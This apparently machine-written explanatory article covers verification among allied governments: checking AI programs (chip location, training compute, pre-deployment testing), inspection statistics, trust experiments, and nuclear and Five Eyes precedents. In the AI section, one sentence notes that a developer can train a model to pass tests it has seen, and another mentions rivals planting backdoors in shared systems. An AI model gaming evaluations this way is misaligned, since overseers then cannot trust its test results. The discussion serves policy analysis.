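# Monitoring and Verification of AI Programs Among Allied Governments

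## Why allied governments would check one another's AI programs

Allied governments monitor one another's AI programs by gathering information about what each state and its companies are building. They verify those programs by judging from evidence whether each state's claims and promises hold. For example, one ally may tell another that a new AI model is safe enough for hospitals and ministries to use, or that the advanced chips it bought have all stayed in the country. The other ally needs a way to know whether such claims are true.

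Checks between allies matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers produce these models through training runs, in which large numbers of specialised chips adjust a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) using vast quantities of data. Engineers measure the computing power used, called compute, in operations or chip-hours. According to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the compute used in frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Few firms can work on this scale, so most governments depend on models built by firms in other countries.

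Several governments have set up offices to test AI models themselves. Britain has the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, and its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links such offices across friendly countries. Much of their interest is in pre-deployment testing, which means checking models for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before public release.

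### What an ally might want to know

Monitoring means gathering information about what another party is doing, with or without its help. Verification means judging from evidence whether a specific claim or commitment is true. For example, officials who study satellite photographs of a new data centre are monitoring it. If they visit and count the chips to check the host government's declaration that the site holds 20,000, they are verifying that declaration. An ally can monitor almost anything, but it can verify a claim only if the claim is precise enough that evidence could show it to be false. It could verify that a model refused 95 of a specified set of 100 requests for help with a nerve agent, but "our model is safe" is too vague to verify.

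The location of chips is the most tangible claim an ally might care about, because a chip is a physical object that someone shipped and that someone can, in principle, go and see. The UN board includes the location of compute, whether coarse or precise, among the things outsiders can verify now or in the near future. The concern is diversion, the movement of a controlled item to an unauthorised user or place. However, a visit cannot show where a chip will be a few days later, and a foreign developer can rent its computing power from abroad without moving it.

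The size of a training run is harder to establish. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) compares the problem with nuclear inspection. Inspectors at a nuclear plant can measure how far the operator has enriched the uranium, and weapons need far higher enrichment than power stations do. Computations leave no physical trace, so a chip used for a month on a forbidden training run looks the same as one used for weather forecasts. Nuclear inspectors can also work out how long a state would need to make enough material for one bomb and time their visits accordingly, but nobody can yet predict improvements in AI well enough to set such a timetable.

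An ally with access to a model can repeat the developer's tests and compare the scores. But a score applies only to the version tested, and a developer who has seen the questions can train the model to pass. The tester may also need to keep some tests secret, because a test of what a model knows about biological weapons contains knowledge about them. Safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with such things, are also hard to verify. According to the UN board, researchers cannot yet read a model's inner workings reliably enough to prove anything about them to another party. An outside tester can therefore see that the model refused a request, but cannot show why, or whether it would refuse a cleverer one.

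Finally, a government may promise to report serious failures to its allies. The allies would need to check that its reports are complete, but they would have no site to visit and nothing to count. The UN board describes four routes to verification: audits by people, software records that resist forgery, mechanisms in the hardware, and legal protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblower protection seems to suit this promise best, since an employee may be the only person who knows what the company left out.

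### Why friends would check at all

The clearest motive is dependence on foreign AI. A government that runs public services on a foreign model takes on the model's faults, and it usually cannot examine the model itself. Harack (2026) notes in *AI Verification* that importing states could benefit if suppliers could prove claims about their products, such as that a service cannot keep the customer's data.

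Allied governments would also check one another to prevent leaks to third parties. If several allies agree to keep certain chips or model weights from a hostile state, that state may still get them through the member with the weakest controls, which harms the other members too. This can happen without any government deciding to break the agreement, for example when an understaffed licensing office lets chips through.

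Competition also puts pressure on companies to cut corners on safety. Testing costs money and delays products, and firms in allied countries compete for the same customers. Harack argues that industry-wide rules need robust evidence of compliance, so that nobody can secretly break them for a competitive advantage. A government that imposes strict testing on its own companies therefore has an interest in knowing whether an ally that signed the same declaration does the same.

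These motives differ from the ones that drive arms control between rivals. The central problem for rivals is what Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse call the assurance dilemma, in which neither side can be confident that the other will keep an agreement, even if both would gain from it. They cite US Vice President JD Vance, who was asked in an interview whether the United States would pause frontier development if the risks became intolerable. He replied that he did not know, partly because China might not pause too. Rivals also have reason to fear cooperation itself. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists dangers that include advancing the rival's own AI, exposing sensitive information and giving the rival a chance to plant a backdoor in shared systems. The paper cites a joint testing exercise by the American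 and British institutes as an ordinary case of collaboration.

Allies expect less cheating from each other than rivals do, and an inspection exposes fewer new secrets because the two governments already share some. But accusing an ally of cheating does more harm than accusing a rival, because an ally has more goodwill to withdraw and may respond by cooperating less on matters unrelated to AI. These differences change how useful a given check is, and simple arithmetic shows by how much.

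### What a check can establish

Suppose an ally declares 50 data centres, 5 of which are in breach of some commitment, and inspectors visit 10 at random. The chance that the first site is clean is 45 in 50. If it is, the chance for the second is 44 in 49, and so on down to 36 in 41 for the tenth. Multiplying these ten fractions gives about 0.31, so the inspectors have about a 31% chance of missing every breach and a 69% chance of finding at least one.

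Visiting a fifth of the sites gives a 69% chance of exposing a breach, which may be enough to deter a government that values its alliance. Inspectors would have to visit 22 sites to raise that chance above 95%. If only one site is in breach, 10 visits have a 20% chance of finding it. All these figures assume that inspectors recognise a breach when they see one and that the list of 50 sites is complete. Random inspection of declared sites gives no information about a site that the host never declared.

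Many checks work at a distance and produce alarms, such as an odd shipping record or a chip that fails to answer a signal, rather than findings. Most of these alarms can be false even when a check catches most cheating. If 2% of partners cheat on a commitment, and a check flags 90% of the cheats but also wrongly flags 5% of the honest partners, then in 1,000 cases it will flag 18 of the 20 cheats and 49 of the 980 honest partners. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27%, will be true.

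Many alarms about allies are false because allies rarely cheat. If 30% of partners cheated, as a government might assume of a hostile power, the same check would flag 270 cheaters and 35 honest partners, so about 89% of its alarms would be correct. An official who is as suspicious of allies as of rivals will often accuse allies wrongly.

Requiring a second alarm raises the share of alarms that are true from about 27% to about 87%. A second check with the same error rates confirms, on average, 16.2 of the 18 true alarms and 2.45 of the 49 false ones. The second check has to be independent of the first, meaning that its mistakes must have different causes. If both draw on the same faulty customs database, the second alarm repeats the error and adds nothing. A government that waits for two alarms before it speaks will also catch fewer cheats, 81% instead of 90%.

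For an ally, the check is most informative when it raises no alarm. Only 2 of the 933 cases without an alarm involve cheating, so a clean result lowers the probability that a partner is cheating from 2% to about 0.2%.

### Whether checking damages trust

This arithmetic leaves out how an ally may react to being asked. People who feel watched may take offence and cooperate less, and economists have measured something close to this in the laboratory. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) describes an experiment that paired a principal, who benefits from effort, with an agent, who decides how much effort to give. The principal could set a minimum before the agent decided. Most agents gave less when the principal did so, although on standard assumptions a minimum can only help the principal, since it rules out the lowest levels of effort and leaves the rest open. When asked about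 the minimum, most of those who had reacted badly said they read it as a signal of distrust. *Procedural Fairness and the Cost of Control* (Kessler and Leider, 2014) reports that in one condition of this experiment, 72 agents gave an average of 23 units when the principal left them free and 17.5 under the minimum.

Later attempts to reproduce the result have had varying success. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one repeat of the study, by Ziegelmeyer and colleagues in 2012, with a "mixed" outcome. Kessler and Leider describe three other teams who could not reproduce the finding that the principal ends up worse off on average, though these teams generally saw some agents hold back when controlled. One of the three measured a drop of 5.3 units, almost the same as the original 5.5, but with only 30 agents in each condition, it could not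 rule out chance. It seems that control puts some people off, and that whether it backfires overall depends on the circumstances.

Kessler and Leider tested control under different circumstances with 464 students in 25 sessions at the University of Pennsylvania. In each round, an agent received 120 units, worth five cents each, and could pass any number to a principal, who received double that number. Control meant a minimum transfer of 4 units. To raise goodwill, the experimenters first let each pair make a non-binding agreement that the agent would transfer 40 units, which would leave both players with 80. They then varied how players could introduce the minimum. Sometimes one player could impose it on the other. Sometimes one player decided before either knew who would be the agent, so the minimum might bind the person who chose it. Sometimes it applied only if both players asked for it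 before they knew their roles.

| How control came about | Average transfer when the other player did not want a minimum | Average transfer when the other player did |
|---|---|---|
| One player imposes it on the other | 29.28 | 23.62 |
| One player imposes it on whoever becomes the agent | 27.27 | 24.95 |
| Both players must agree to it | 19.78 | 22.22 |

The figures are for pairs who had made the agreement. The fall in the top row is statistically significant, but the smaller fall in the middle row could easily be chance. The rise in the bottom row is significant in a comparison of individual subjects (p = 0.02) and marginal in a comparison of whole sessions (p = 0.08). Among pairs with no agreement, a request for control never lowered the average transfer.

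Consent removed agents' negative reaction to control, which seems to favour mutual checks that governments agree on beforehand. But agents in the consent condition gave less overall than agents in the other conditions, and even their higher figure in the table, 22.22, is below what agents gave under one-sided control.

Kessler and Leider also found that control backfires only when it is one-sided, too weak to get much out of selfish people, and used where goodwill is already high. A token inspection regime that one ally imposes on another meets all three conditions, so weak checks may do the most harm between the friendliest allies.

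It is unclear how far these findings apply to states. The subjects were students who played anonymous one-shot games for small sums, whereas allied governments deal with one another for decades and have ministries to manage friction between them. The experiments also tested a restriction on what the agent could do, while an inspection by itself only reveals what a government is doing. Officials might resent inspection more or less than restriction, and the experiments did not compare the two.

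### Transparency against security

Inspection is risky even for a state that has kept every promise, because inspectors who come to confirm that a base has no forbidden weapons also learn its layout. Coe and Vaynman (2019) build a theory of failed arms agreements on this point in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They argue that fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why states so seldom limit their weapons, because a state can always prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect.

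They formalise the argument as a bargaining game between two states. One is tempted to arm in secret. The other watches, and detects an attempt with some probability τ in each period. A deal can survive the temptation only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V).

The right side is the temptation to cheat. There, λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, k is the cost of the attempt, W is what the cheating state can expect once armed, and V is what it can expect if the other side catches and punishes it. The left side is what the cheating state stands to lose. S is the surplus the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, and it is also the most the watching state can offer as a reward. The bracket is the chance that the cheating comes to light, either because it succeeds and becomes obvious or because the watching state spots it first. The discount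 factor δ is slightly below one because later gains count for less.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that cheating costs almost nothing and that its prize, W − V, is worth four times the surplus. If an attempt has a 5% chance of success per period, the watcher needs about a 16% chance of detecting it for the deal to hold. If the chance of success is 10%, the watcher needs about a 33% chance. The faster a cheat could succeed, the higher this minimum chance of detection, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

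An agreement must allow enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. A workable agreement exists only if the least openness that deters cheating is no greater than the most that the inspected state can safely allow. Perfect detection is never necessary. If inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

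Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three historical cases. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, France insisted on inspections to confirm that Germany was militarily weaker, while Britain, its recent wartime ally, resisted them for fear of exposing its own weaknesses. Limits on large warships succeeded because spies could count the ships without anyone's permission. Most Cold War arms agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

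Together these arms races make up almost 40% of all the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the arming better inspection could have prevented. In all three cases, the distrust was also between actual or expected enemies. And Coe and Vaynman assume that the monitoring state sometimes misses cheating but never sees cheating where there is none, so their theory leaves out false alarms, the problem that matters most for allies.

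Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be least risky in a country with a free press, where the relevant sites belong to civilian firms with no part in military or internal security. Private companies own most of the data centres used for frontier models in allied democracies, and an ally is unlikely to use what its inspectors learn about a site to plan an air strike. By that reasoning, allies can be far more open with one another than rivals can.

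Checking AI programs also requires more openness, because inspectors must look harder at anything that resembles ordinary civilian equipment, and frontier data centres are ordinary civilian equipment. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes how states may want to limit the military uses of a technology, but not at the expense of valuable civilian ones. The secrets at risk are also different. AI companies most want to protect their methods and model weights from competitors, many of them in allied countries. An ally with its own AI industry could therefore benefit from a careless inspection without turning hostile.

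### Checks as a source of trust

Commitments on AI are new, and no government has much of a record of keeping them. Opponents of checking tend to overlook this when they argue that inspections erode existing trust. An honest ally that cannot prove its honesty looks the same as a dishonest one. The UN board therefore lists building confidence, by letting parties demonstrate that they comply, as one purpose of verification, alongside detecting and deterring violations. Coe and Vaynman go further, arguing that with enough monitoring the other side would notice and answer any cheating at once, which would make trust unnecessary. Few allies would want their relationship to rest on monitoring alone, but it can let a government rely on a partner's safety commitments without first spending years forming an opinion of that partner.

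Much depends on whether a check can confirm one fact without revealing anything else. Harack thinks computing makes this easier than older forms of inspection did, because a human inspector remembers whatever he sees, while both sides can read a program line by line beforehand and confirm that it will report only the agreed result. AISI, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have run a demonstration in which they examined the code together and then ran it on data that each kept hidden from the others. The method relies on confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that isolates a calculation from the machine's owner. Harack and the UN board both doubt that it would withstand a determined attack by a state as capable as the United States or China. An ally has less reason to mount such an attack, so the method may already be good enough for use between allies, even if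 it is too weak for a treaty between rivals.

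## Nuclear weapons shared by the United States with Britain and NATO

Since 1943, with one long interruption, the United States has shared nuclear secrets with Britain. Since the late 1950s it has also stationed bombs in other NATO countries for allied pilots to drop in a war. American officials had to judge whether an ally could keep a secret and, in NATO, whether an allied officer might take a weapon without permission. Declassified documents record how they checked for these risks and some of what they missed.

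### The wartime partnership and the McMahon Act

In August 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement*, which joined British work on an atomic bomb to the much larger American project. They promised never to use the weapon against each other, to use it against a third country only if both consented, and to share information about it with others only if both agreed. Churchill also gave up any claim to post-war commercial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair.

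A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian oversaw the work from Washington. It reviewed every part of the project, allocated scarce materials and settled disputes about what the agreement meant. Its members and their immediate technical advisers could see everything, and scientists could exchange ideas with counterparts working on the same problem. But British access to the design and operation of the large production plants had to be arranged case by case, with the committee's approval. Since the United States was building those plants, Britain had the weakest claim to the knowledge it would most need to build its own bomb.

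Britain exercised its right of consent on 4 July 1945. The US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) record Field Marshal Wilson telling the committee that his government agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan.

The promise to share information did not last as well. In November 1945 President Harry Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by the State Department adviser Arneson, recounts how the United States and Britain fell out over what this meant. Britain announced that it would build reactors to make plutonium, and American officials doubted that they should help build them in a country so exposed to attack. Prime Minister Clement Attlee argued that Britain had earned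 the help by giving up its own atomic projects at home during the war. Truman replied that he had understood the phrase to cover only basic science, and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed. Because the two governments read the promise differently, neither could show that the other had broken it.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act, gave a civilian Atomic Energy Commission control of all American atomic weapons and banned the transfer of data on making them, even to wartime partners. Most members of Congress had never heard of the Quebec Agreement, because the American and British governments had kept it secret. Britain published it as a command paper only in 1954, according to the UK Parliament's official treaty record, *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943).

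Britain still had uranium because an interim deal of July 1946 split new ore equally between the two countries. Stocks piled up in Britain while the American program ran short. In November 1947 the American members of the committee met to plan talks that would clear up "misunderstandings" and obtain more ore, according to the US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947). Under the resulting *modus vivendi* of January 1948, the United States received most of the available uranium, and the Quebec Agreement lapsed, along with Britain's right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb. In return, the United States agreed to exchange information with Britain in nine areas, as far as American law allowed. Arneson acknowledged that Washington shared less than the British wanted. By then Attlee and a small group of ministers had secretly decided to build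 a British bomb.

### The Fuchs case and the British tests

British police arrested the physicist Klaus Fuchs in February 1950 for passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Fuchs had fled Nazi Germany in 1933, become a British citizen and received clearance for atomic work in 1941. American officials relied on that clearance when he joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb program, in 1943. British vetting missed him for more than eight years. American codebreakers identified him from intercepted Soviet messages in a program called VENONA, so the failure was discovered by monitoring an enemy.

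Talks on closer cooperation between the United States, Britain and Canada stopped when Fuchs was arrested. The Press' *Official U.S. Discussions* (1950), a newspaper report from that week, quotes Senator Eugene Millikin, who wanted an inventory to see "if we have any secrets left". Some congressmen predicted new opposition to sharing weapon secrets with either ally. But British government historians argue in *What's the Context* (2020) that the basic relationship stayed solid, including in intelligence, and that the discovery of American spies made it harder to blame British security alone.

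Britain then tightened its vetting by introducing full background investigations for new applicants to its atomic program and promising to investigate existing staff. In April 1956 a Captain Waters gave the US Atomic Energy Commission a favourable report on his survey of the British security system. One commissioner, Thomas Murray, also wanted the FBI's opinion, including a comparison with American security, according to the minutes of the Atomic Energy Commission (1956).

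Britain showed that it could build nuclear weapons without American help by exploding an atomic bomb off the coast of Australia in October 1952 and testing hydrogen bombs in the Pacific in 1957. Withholding designs from Britain therefore protected few secrets and forced both countries to pay for the same research. After the Soviet Union launched its first Sputnik satellites in late 1957, the Eisenhower administration asked Congress to relax the legal limits on sharing nuclear weapons information in order to strengthen its alliances.

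Congress did so in 1958, with conditions. One condition required an ally to have already made substantial progress on its own weapons. According to the US Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), this in effect limited detailed cooperation on weapons to Britain. The condition thus rewarded Britain for developing its own weapons, which the McMahon Act was meant to discourage. Congress also gave itself 60 days to block any new agreement.

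The United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement in July 1958. It allows them to exchange classified information on weapon design, and later amendments widened the transfers of material and parts. The governments repeatedly extended the time limit on the transfer provisions, then removed it in 2024. A British minister told Parliament in 1985 that an atomic control office in London handled part of the agreement's daily administration (Hansard 1985). The agreement contains no system for inspecting each other's arsenals, but scientists from both countries compare results in joint working groups. This probably makes false claims harder to sustain than occasional visits would, because a specialist working on the same problem can tell when a colleague's figures make no sense.

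### Custody and dual control in NATO

NATO's other members had no nuclear weapons of their own. In December 1957 NATO's heads of government agreed to stock American warheads in Europe, and the United States found a way for allied forces to train to use them without owning them. It supplied the warheads and the troops who kept custody of them. The host country supplied the aircraft or missiles, built the storage sites and guarded their perimeters. In a war, if the president authorized it, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, an American general, would order the American custodians to hand the weapons over to allied units.

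Officials defined custody as enough control over a weapon that a person without authority would need "an act of force" to obtain it. The method depended on the weapon. For short-range rockets, the American custodian kept the nuclear capsule or an arming plug, without which the warhead could not explode. For Nike Hercules air defence missiles, which had to stand ready on their launchers, the custodians held the arming plugs and motor igniters and controlled the firing console.

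The Thor missiles that Britain received under a February 1958 agreement had dual control. A launch required two keys, one held by a British officer and the other by an American. Either government could therefore prevent a launch, and each could see at the console that the other had not acted alone.

American custody rules also applied to some American troops. As late as 1969, state National Guard units ran more than half of the active air defence sites in the continental United States. Federal detachments held the arming plugs at those sites too, because guardsmen were not employees of the Defense Department.

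The need to launch quickly undermined the custody system. In 1960 NATO's supreme commander put two aircraft in each nuclear-capable allied squadron on quick reaction alert, ready to take off within 15 minutes with American nuclear bombs already attached. Custodians could not hold back a vital part of these bombs, so the remaining safeguard was an American guard on the tarmac.

The law forbade any foreign government to possess an American atomic weapon but did not use the word "custody", and officials disagreed about what it allowed. In February 1960 Congressman Chet Holifield, acting chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, accepted that a guarded aircraft on the ground was still in American custody but thought possession passed to the ally at take-off. Senator Clinton Anderson, the committee's chairman, thought that attaching the bomb to the aircraft already amounted to joint possession.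 The State and Defense departments maintained that the arrangements were lawful while the aircraft was on the ground, and that the president could let it take off if an attack was imminent.

### The committee's visit to Europe

In November and December 1960, members of the Joint Committee visited 15 nuclear sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey, with a member of the Atomic Energy Commission and Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They were checking the Defense Department's 1958 assurance to Congress that nuclear components would stay separate from aircraft and missiles.

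In the best-known story of the trip, relayed by Burr (2014) in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*, Agnew recalled an airfield where a young American soldier guarded fighter-bombers with German markings that carried American nuclear bombs. Agnew asked the soldier what he would do if the pilots ran out and started to take off without orders. The soldier was unsure, so Agnew advised him to shoot at the bombs. Agnew told the story decades later, and some details may have been embellished, but the committee's own report from early 1961 also describes complete weapons aboard alert aircraft.

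The committee also found that at one base, the link to the supreme commander in Paris ran over commercial and local telephone lines. Little classified information had reached the allied crews who would use the weapons, even where Washington had already given it to their governments. In several countries the military had made arrangements without telling Congress.

The committee concluded that the State and Defense departments had failed to comply with the intent of the Atomic Energy Act. It did not accuse any ally of trying to take a weapon. The visit had exposed a breach by American commanders, who had changed the alert rules without informing the legislators responsible for overseeing them. Inspecting an ally also allows a government to check its own officials, and in this case Congress could learn what they were doing only by travelling to the bases.

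A 1961 military review led by General Earle Partridge judged the safeguards adequate for weapons under American control but recommended steps to prevent the seizure of those assigned to allied forces, according to *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, an OpEdNews repost of a text by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington.

Holifield told General Lyman Lemnitzer, the incoming supreme commander, at a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that custody of some weapons had passed to friendly nations "for all practical purposes", leaving only "token custody" in American hands. He worried about sabotage and espionage in countries with unstable governments, and about what he called a colonel's revolt, in which local officers would seize the bombs. He also said that most of Congress believed the law was working as written when the government was in fact evading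 it.

### The coded locks

Agnew and the committee proposed an electronic lock, which became known as a permissive action link, that would keep a weapon from working until someone entered a code. In April 1962 President John F. Kennedy told the Atomic Energy Commission to develop and produce these locks as soon as practicable for weapons assigned to allied forces, and he called for an urgent effort to install them in weapons deployed abroad. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*, a collection of declassified orders, lists a directive on locks for NATO weapons from June 1962 and another from March 1963 that gave the project the highest national priority.

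Locks on the bombs made security depend less on whether a sentry would fire on an ally, because an officer who seized a bomb would still need a code that Americans kept elsewhere. The locks also revealed nothing about the host's forces, and the United States did not have to judge any pilot's loyalty to use them. It could therefore guard against a rare betrayal without accusing anyone of planning one.

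Military leaders objected to the locks on practical grounds. Lemnitzer warned that a nuclear war might destroy headquarters and communications, leaving American troops with weapons they had no code to use. He and Holifield thought locks unnecessary on weapons held only by American forces, such as those on American ships. Burr cites the former launch officer Bruce Blair, who says that American Minuteman missiles had no locking codes until 1977.

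Officials also argued about whether to treat all allies alike. Some of Kennedy's advisers wanted uniform rules, and when Washington decided not to give two-stage weapons (hydrogen bombs) to allied alert forces, it also withdrew them from American alert units. Kessler and Leider's results on one-sided control partly support the advisers' view. Holifield thought uniformity "completely wrong", because the law required a separate judgement of each country's ability to keep secrets. Lemnitzer agreed that NATO had never worked that way. Kennedy soon relaxed the restriction, allowing the alert aircraft to carry the weapons in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis.

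By September 1962 a team from the Defense Department, the Atomic Energy Commission and the committee's staff had returned to Europe and reported that security had also greatly improved for weapons assigned to NATO. The military was choosing and training its American custodians more carefully, with checks on their background and emotional stability.

### The Nuclear Planning Group and inspection today

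The locks strengthened American control but gave allies no say in how the weapons would be used, so NATO's defence ministers set up the Nuclear Planning Group in December 1966. Its members discuss nuclear policy, the forces assigned to it and the procedures for consultation in a crisis. Every NATO member except France takes part, whether or not it hosts weapons. The group has no veto, and only the American president can authorise the use of an American bomb.

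American bombs remain at allied air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. A small American munitions squadron at each base holds them in underground vaults inside the aircraft shelters, while the host's troops guard the base. American inspectors regularly test how the squadron handles, secures and accounts for its weapons. Allied pilots, ground crews and aircraft must qualify for the nuclear role, and NATO evaluators test the units in exercises. The host therefore receives a detailed assessment of its own competence but cannot assess American custody in the same way.

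A US Air Force review in February 2008 showed how much these inspections could leave unresolved. The Air Force ordered it because a crew had unknowingly flown six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana in August 2007, a mistake that went unnoticed for about a day and a half. The reviewers also visited the European bases and concluded that most would need significant additional resources to meet American security requirements, citing faults in fences, lighting, support buildings and security systems. At some sites, conscripts with only nine months of service were helping to guard the weapons.

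The United States relied on the host countries to guard the bombs, and the hosts had fallen short of American standards for funding and experienced staff, though they had not cheated in secret. Two years later, peace activists climbed into the Belgian base at Kleine Brogel and walked among the aircraft shelters before guards stopped them.

NATO's nuclear mission is growing again. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) conclude that NATO and Russian decisions together are increasing the role of nuclear weapons in Europe. Britain hosted American nuclear bombs until about 2006, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. In June 2025 Britain announced that it would buy twelve F-35A aircraft and use them to join NATO's nuclear mission. The campaign groups NIS and Nukewatch UK argue that the purchase mainly distracts from doubts about America's relationship with Europe.

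### Whether shared control built trust

Defenders of nuclear sharing can point to how long it has lasted and to countries that did not build a bomb. West Germany and Italy had the industry to try, but both joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and stayed in NATO's sharing arrangements. American protection, the treaty and domestic opposition also contributed, but sharing gave both countries a role in planning and training that promises of protection alone would not have.

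Washington also told its allies less than they supposed. In January 1962 NATO's council adopted, as a basis for planning, force goals that included many more nuclear delivery systems. American officials then decided they had no obligation to supply warheads for all of them. Historians at the US Department of Defense found no evidence that anyone ever explicitly told the allies of this decision. A 1960 plan to arm British fighters with American nuclear rockets was classified partly to keep other allies from learning how much cooperation Britain was getting. Funding ran out before the plan took effect.

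A Kennedy administration order of October 1962 warned that it was hard to stop a cooperation program once training or the delivery of aircraft had begun. It required the president to approve each new program in principle before anyone shared classified information, so that allied governments would not prepare for weapons they would never get. The rule was more honest with allies, although it left the decision entirely with Washington.

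France rejected the bargain. Holifield opposed giving France advanced nuclear information, and told Lemnitzer that he feared Communist influence in the French civil service and chaos if President Charles de Gaulle died. De Gaulle was already building a separate French force and refused to place it under American control. In 1966 he withdrew France from NATO's integrated command, partly because of American suspicion.

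Britain gained access to American weapon designs after it had tested its own weapons and let American officers examine its security. The non-nuclear allies had less to offer, and the custody rules gave them few ways to check American conduct. They could refuse to let their own pilots fly nuclear missions. But after the Thor missiles left Britain in 1963, no British officer held a key that could stop an American launch from British soil, and Britain had to rely on an understanding that the two governments would decide jointly.

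## Intelligence sharing in the Five Eyes

In March 1946, the United States and Britain agreed to continue sharing almost everything their codebreakers produced. Five months later, Congress ended the exchange of atomic secrets with Britain. The March agreement, now called UKUSA, grew into the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The agreement covers signals intelligence, which agencies gather mainly by intercepting and decoding other countries' messages. Each member needs to know that the others report honestly and protect what they receive, but the published rules do not provide for inspectors.

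The US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ, released the early texts of the UKUSA agreement in 2010. According to the NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010), the agreement is still the foundation of their cooperation. The current version is secret, so most of the published rules date from 1961 or earlier.

### What the partners share and what they may withhold

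The fullest version is a revision that officials of the two agencies settled informally in October 1956, which appears in the NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955). By default, each agency gives the other its finished reports, technical material and raw traffic (intercepted messages not yet decoded or analysed) "continuously, currently, and without request". Each also tells the other about its activities, priorities and facilities, including planned ones.

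A partner can exclude the results of a piece of work from sharing only if the other partner agrees. It can withhold a method or technique without the other's agreement, but it must notify the other and describe what it is withholding well enough to convey its significance. This clause is nearly the same in a November 1945 draft, also in the NSA release. The withholding agency judges whether its own description is good enough, and the other partner cannot confirm that it received every notice it was due.

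In an appendix that took effect in 1955, the negotiators wrote that giving one side sole responsibility for a major task was "undesirable and impracticable" as a main principle. The agencies were to suggest ways to avoid duplication, but to keep exchanging raw traffic regardless of any informal arrangements. Many accounts describe the partners as dividing the world into regions, and some specialisation did follow. Australia, for example, became solely responsible for reporting on a number of targets in Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore, where it had the linguists and the listening posts.

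Canada's terms were narrower. Under the *CANUSA Agreement* (1949), which Canada's signals agency (CSE) has published, the United States and Canada exchanged translations and summaries only on request or when the producer thought the other would be interested. Each supplied methods relevant to the other's tasks. Either could withhold anything whose release it considered harmful to its national interest, without the other's consent.

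Whoever produces intelligence keeps control of it after sharing it, a rule known as originator consent. In 1956 neither the NSA nor GCHQ could pass the other's reports to Canada, Australia or New Zealand without permission, apart from agreed exceptions. Each also needed the other's agreement before dealing with outside countries on communications intelligence. The campaign group Privacy International obtained, through a lawsuit, a 1961 agreement covering all classified information that the American and British governments exchange. The group's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018) explains that the recipient may not release such information to a third government without approval, or use it for any purpose except the one given.

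Some governments have applied the originator consent rule to their own oversight bodies, so a parliamentary committee may need a foreign agency's permission to see intelligence that agency supplied. Privacy International argues that this can cripple independent oversight, though it accepts that the rule sometimes protects people by keeping information from a government that would misuse it. Requiring consent also does not correct inaccurate intelligence. Canada produced inaccurate intelligence about Maher Arar, a Canadian citizen, that later reached the United States. American officials detained Arar for 12 days and then sent him to Syria, where his captors tortured him.

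### Checks without inspectors

Britain and the United States based their security regulations on common rules, first set out in the *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946). By 1953, according to the NSA's *Final Report* (1953) on an Anglo-American planning conference, each side had to investigate and clear nearly everyone who worked with intercepted communications. Each told the other its vetting standards and roughly how many cleared people worked in each department. Staff with precise knowledge of the most sensitive codebreaking could not take assignments where an enemy might capture them. Each government could compare the other's vetting standards with its own, but it relied mainly on its partner's word that officials applied them.

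Raw intercepts are firmer evidence than finished reports. An agency that receives only a report has to trust the analyst who wrote it, but one that also has the intercepts can decode and translate them itself and check whether they support the conclusion. A partner that wanted to invent a report would also have to invent the messages behind it, and the other agency might be listening to the same transmitter. This ability to check is a side effect of a system built for efficiency, and it works best where coverage overlaps. An agency that saves money by leaving a region entirely to an ally loses its means of noticing what the ally leaves out.

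Exchanged staff see more of a partner's work than reports contain. Under the 1956 text, each side keeps a senior liaison officer in the other's country. Liaison officers normally have unrestricted access to the parts of the host agency that produce communications intelligence, except areas holding material the host does not exchange. In Melbourne, British, Australian and New Zealand staff worked together in one centre. GCHQ controlled the centre's technical work and had to notify the NSA before agreeing to any new task for it.

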